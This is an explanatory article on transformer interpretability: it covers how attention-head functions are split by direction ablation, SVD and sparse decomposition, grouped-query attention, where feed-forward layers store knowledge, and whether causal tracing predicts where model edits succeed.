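An invented head shows why ablation alone can't separate two such jobs. Suppose the model has to continue "Yesterday, the keys to the cabinet" with "is", "are", "was" or "were". The head adds 2 along a direction u if the subject is plural, or −2 if it is singular. It adds 3 along another direction w, at right angles to u, if the sentence is about the past, or −3 if it is about the present. Its output here is

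a = 2u + 3w

The amount along u raises the logits of the plural verbs and lowers those of the singular ones by the same amount. The amount along w does the same for past and present verbs. If nothing else in the model affects the choice, the probabilities are:

| Edit | Output | "is" | "are" | "was" | "were" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2u + 3w | 0% | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Zero the head | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
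| Remove only u | 3w | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Remove only w | 2u | 1% | 49% | 1% | 49% |

If zeroing a head removes a model's preference for "were" over both "was" and "are", someone studying agreement would call it an agreement head, and someone studying tense would call it a tense head. Running both tests would reveal both losses, but would not show whether the head does two separate jobs or one job that both choices depend on.

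Removing one direction at a time separates the two. If u has length 1, the edited output is a − (a · u)u, which leaves the information about tense untouched. Patching in the head's output from "Yesterday, the key to the cabinet" would also work, because it changes the 2 to −2 and leaves the 3 alone. But both methods work only for distinctions the researcher has already thought of.

Working with features can also reveal what a group of heads passes on. Earlier work on the "Mary" and "John" task had found that some heads send a signal about the position of the repeated name, but had not identified the signal. The features suggested that it records whether the name came before or after "and". Kissane and colleagues tested this by replacing the outputs of two attention layers with outputs from other prompts. Changing the names, adding text before the sentence and adding more text between the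 two mentions of the repeated name kept 93% of the logit gap, measured relative to zero ablation. Changing only "and" to "alongside" kept 43%.

### Splitting a head into directions

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, divide heads using singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of simpler ones. A head's value matrix and output projection multiply together into one matrix, which becomes

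W_V W_O = Σₖ σₖ rₖwₖᵀ

For a stream vector x, each term adds σₖ(x · rₖ)wₖ. It takes the component of x along rₖ, multiplies this component by a fixed strength σₖ, and writes the result along wₖ. A head in GPT-2 small has about 64 such terms. The researchers also split the feed-forward matrices and the matrix that determines attention into terms like these.

They then froze the model and gave every direction a gate mₖ between 0 and 1, which they trained to minimise

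loss = divergence from the original model's predictions + λ Σₖ mₖ

For most of the matrices, closing a gate replaces the direction's contribution with its contribution on an altered prompt, not with zero, which limits the damage from unfamiliar inputs.

On the "Mary" and "John" task, about 9% of the directions gave 70% accuracy, compared with 79% for the full model. The chosen directions reproduced the model's predictions much better than random directions or those with the largest σ. On the task of choosing "he" or "she", about 3% of the directions gave 75% accuracy, compared with 77% for the full model. The results were weaker on a task about comparing numbers, where the exact-match score was 0.33.

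Ahmad and colleagues examined head 6 in layer 9, one of the heads that copy the right name. One direction separated names from actions, with average values of 3.52 for names and −4.44 for words such as "went" and "gave". Another responded more strongly to names at their first mention, with a value of 5.22 for the first "Kevin" in one prompt and 2.07 for the next mention. A third responded to the first token of any text, at 20 to 25 times its value elsewhere.

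The first two of these could be parts of a single job, finding the people in a sentence, while the response to the first token looks unrelated. The researchers describe what each direction responds to, but say they haven't fully established its causal role in the model's behaviour. They tested only GPT-2 small.

Singular directions may not be the right units either. The decomposition always returns directions at right angles, so it would not separate two concepts whose directions were 60 degrees apart. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) suggests that a head may represent each concept by a combination of a few singular directions, which would let it recognise more concepts than it has directions. The paper adds that some tasks, such as detecting that two tokens are identical, don't correspond to any small set of directions.

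### Units spread over several heads

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that one head can have several functions and one function can be spread over several heads. Its method replaces an attention layer with thousands of much smaller units, each writing along a single direction, and trains them to reproduce the original layer's output. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads in each layer, and only 64 are active at any token.

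The researchers then calculated how much of each unit came from each original head, and counted the heads needed to account for 90% of the unit. About half of the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. Elsewhere, the paper gives the share of units spread over several heads as about 25%, which doesn't fit this breakdown. One unit, which predicts "you" when an earlier phrase containing it recurs, came almost equally from two heads in layer 5. Removing either head would take away only about half of what the unit writes, even if no backup heads compensated for the loss.

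In Llama-3.1-8B, information about a single number can be split across several units. For "36 + 62 =", three units retrieve the first number: one responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. These units are in layer 16, and similar ones for the second number are in layer 15. Bair and colleagues' two most important mathematics heads are in the same layers, so the units may come from those heads, which would be worth checking. If they do, each head retrieves several pieces of partial information about a number, and removing the head removes all of them at once.

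The number of units depends partly on the method. The researchers list three separate units in one layer for abbreviations in parentheses, which a coarser decomposition might have merged. The units also aren't fully independent, because groups share the weights that determine where they attend. When He and colleagues gave each unit its own simpler attention calculation, the replacement became much less accurate.

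According to *HydraHead* (2026), most modern large language models use *grouped-query attention*, in which several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads and eight sets of keys and values per layer, so four heads share each set. Each head still has its own query matrix and output projection. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that heads in the same group can therefore contribute differently to the logits.

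"Removing a head" can mean zeroing its output or deleting the weights behind it. These edits have different effects in models where groups of four heads share key weights. Zeroing one head's output leaves the other three in its group unchanged, but deleting a single key weight affects all four, as *QK-Wanda* (2026) explains.

Heads in a group also tend to be active together. In Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues found an average correlation strength of 0.360 between the output sizes of heads in the same group, compared with 0.176 for other heads in the same layer. This doesn't establish that the heads do the same job, but if they often attend to the same tokens, they pass on much the same information, and removing one may have little effect. Studies of these models could test this by comparing the damage from removing a whole group with the damage from removing four heads from different groups.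 The question doesn't arise for T5-Base or GPT-2, where every head has its own keys and values.

### The part played by feed-forward layers

A concept may also be mostly outside the heads. The survey *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) describes two main hypotheses about where transformers store knowledge, one favouring the feed-forward layers and the other attention. The case for feed-forward layers begins with their structure. Leaving out constants, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes such a layer's output as

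output = Σᵢ φ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here φ is a simple non-linear function. Each neuron i responds when the stream vector x matches its pattern kᵢ, and then adds vᵢ to the stream. Researchers also call kᵢ and vᵢ keys and values, but a neuron's are fixed weights, while a head's are computed from each text. A neuron could therefore respond to "France" and add information about Paris without reading any other token.

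A 2023 post on an online research forum described pruning Meta's OPT and Galactica models to make them worse at predicting computer code but not other text, or the reverse. Pruning feed-forward neurons separated the two abilities better than pruning attention did, and the post's author tentatively concluded that attention is more general and feed-forward layers are more task-specific. Separating Python from other code was much harder than separating code from other text.

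This work was exploratory, and the author warned that it probably had many methodological flaws. The author scored feed-forward neurons by how often they were active and attention by other statistics, so the difference may come from the scoring rather than the layers. The author also pruned individual numbers within the heads' outputs, ignored how heads choose where to attend, and measured only next-token accuracy. The conclusion is compatible with Bair and colleagues' results if most heads are general and a few are not.

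Armengol-Estapé, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?*, tried to find knowledge about realistic subjects, mostly in finance. "Statically" here means from the weights alone, without running the model. They treated each weight vector as if it were the embedding of a word, found those most similar to "CEO", and set them to zero. They then asked the models to name the chief executives of 500 companies, with questions about capital cities as a control. In preliminary experiments, the method was more accurate for feed-forward layers than for attention, so most of the tests used only the first half of each feed-forward layer (the kᵢ above) or the second (the vᵢ). These are the results for the first half:

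| Model | Share of vectors removed | CEOs, chosen vectors removed | CEOs, random vectors removed | Capitals, chosen vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.1% | 69.1% | 97.9% | 100.0% |
| OPT-6.7B | 2% | 7.2% | 86.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 2% | 13.6% | 75.9% | 70.8% |
| Bloom-176B | 2% | 15.0% | 87.3% | 99.2% |

The removal was highly selective in most models, though less so in GPT-NeoX. The method worked well for film directors but less consistently for stock-market tickers. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues suggest that the method's success depends on how specific the search word is.

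These results don't establish that the removed vectors held the executives' names. Vectors similar to "CEO" may instead help the model interpret the question, in which case the names could be intact. Asking who runs each company, without using the word "CEO", would help distinguish these possibilities.

### What a location is good for

One reason to locate a concept is to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether knowing where a fact is helps with that, using feed-forward layers in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They located facts by *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching:

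1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and record the probability of "Seattle".
2. Add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" very unlikely.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the original outputs of five neighbouring feed-forward layers at one token.
4. Calculate how much of the lost probability returns:

tracing effect = (P restored − P noisy) / (P original − P noisy)

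They then used ROME, a method that changes one feed-forward matrix, to make the model give a false answer, such as that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. They did this for 652 facts at nine layers. If tracing finds the best place to edit, edits should work better at layers with a larger tracing effect.

The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

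ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried less successful editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it, but tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers have added.

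Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with attention heads. They tested Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, on questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Following earlier work, they used classifiers to choose the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple "truthful" direction to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, and worked much better than adding one to random heads.

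This result doesn't establish that truthfulness is in the 16 heads, because when the researchers trained the edit to be as effective as possible, 16 random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as adjusting every layer's output matrix. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five worked equally well, and none of those five had scored highly with the classifiers. The chosen heads kept only a small advantage on multiple-choice questions. The study covers one broad behaviour in one model, and a narrower concept might be harder to control from an arbitrary head. Still, a successful edit is weak evidence of location unless the same kind of edit fails elsewhere.

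Hase and colleagues respond to their own result by distinguishing tracing, which measures where the model carries information about a fact, from editing, which tests where a change can alter the answer. A location might therefore predict the effect of removing a component without identifying the best place to edit. Bair and colleagues' results are an example of useful prediction, since removing the heads they chose using 100 word problems also ruined the model's performance on a separate arithmetic test.

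The effect of removing a head does not always predict whether editing it will work. Suppose, as an invented example, that the logit of "are" is 4 higher than that of "is". Head A supplies 3 of this gap, head B supplies none, and no other head compensates if either is missing. Removing A cuts the gap to 1, and removing B does nothing. But training B to add 5 in favour of "is" would make the gap −1, so the model would choose the wrong verb. Removal measures only what a head already contributes, so it cannot show whether later layers would respond to what the head could be made to write, which is what an edit depends on.

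Wang and Veitch's method could test this distinction directly. Researchers could measure the damage from removing each head, train the best possible edit at the same head, and correlate the damage with the edit's effect across the whole model.
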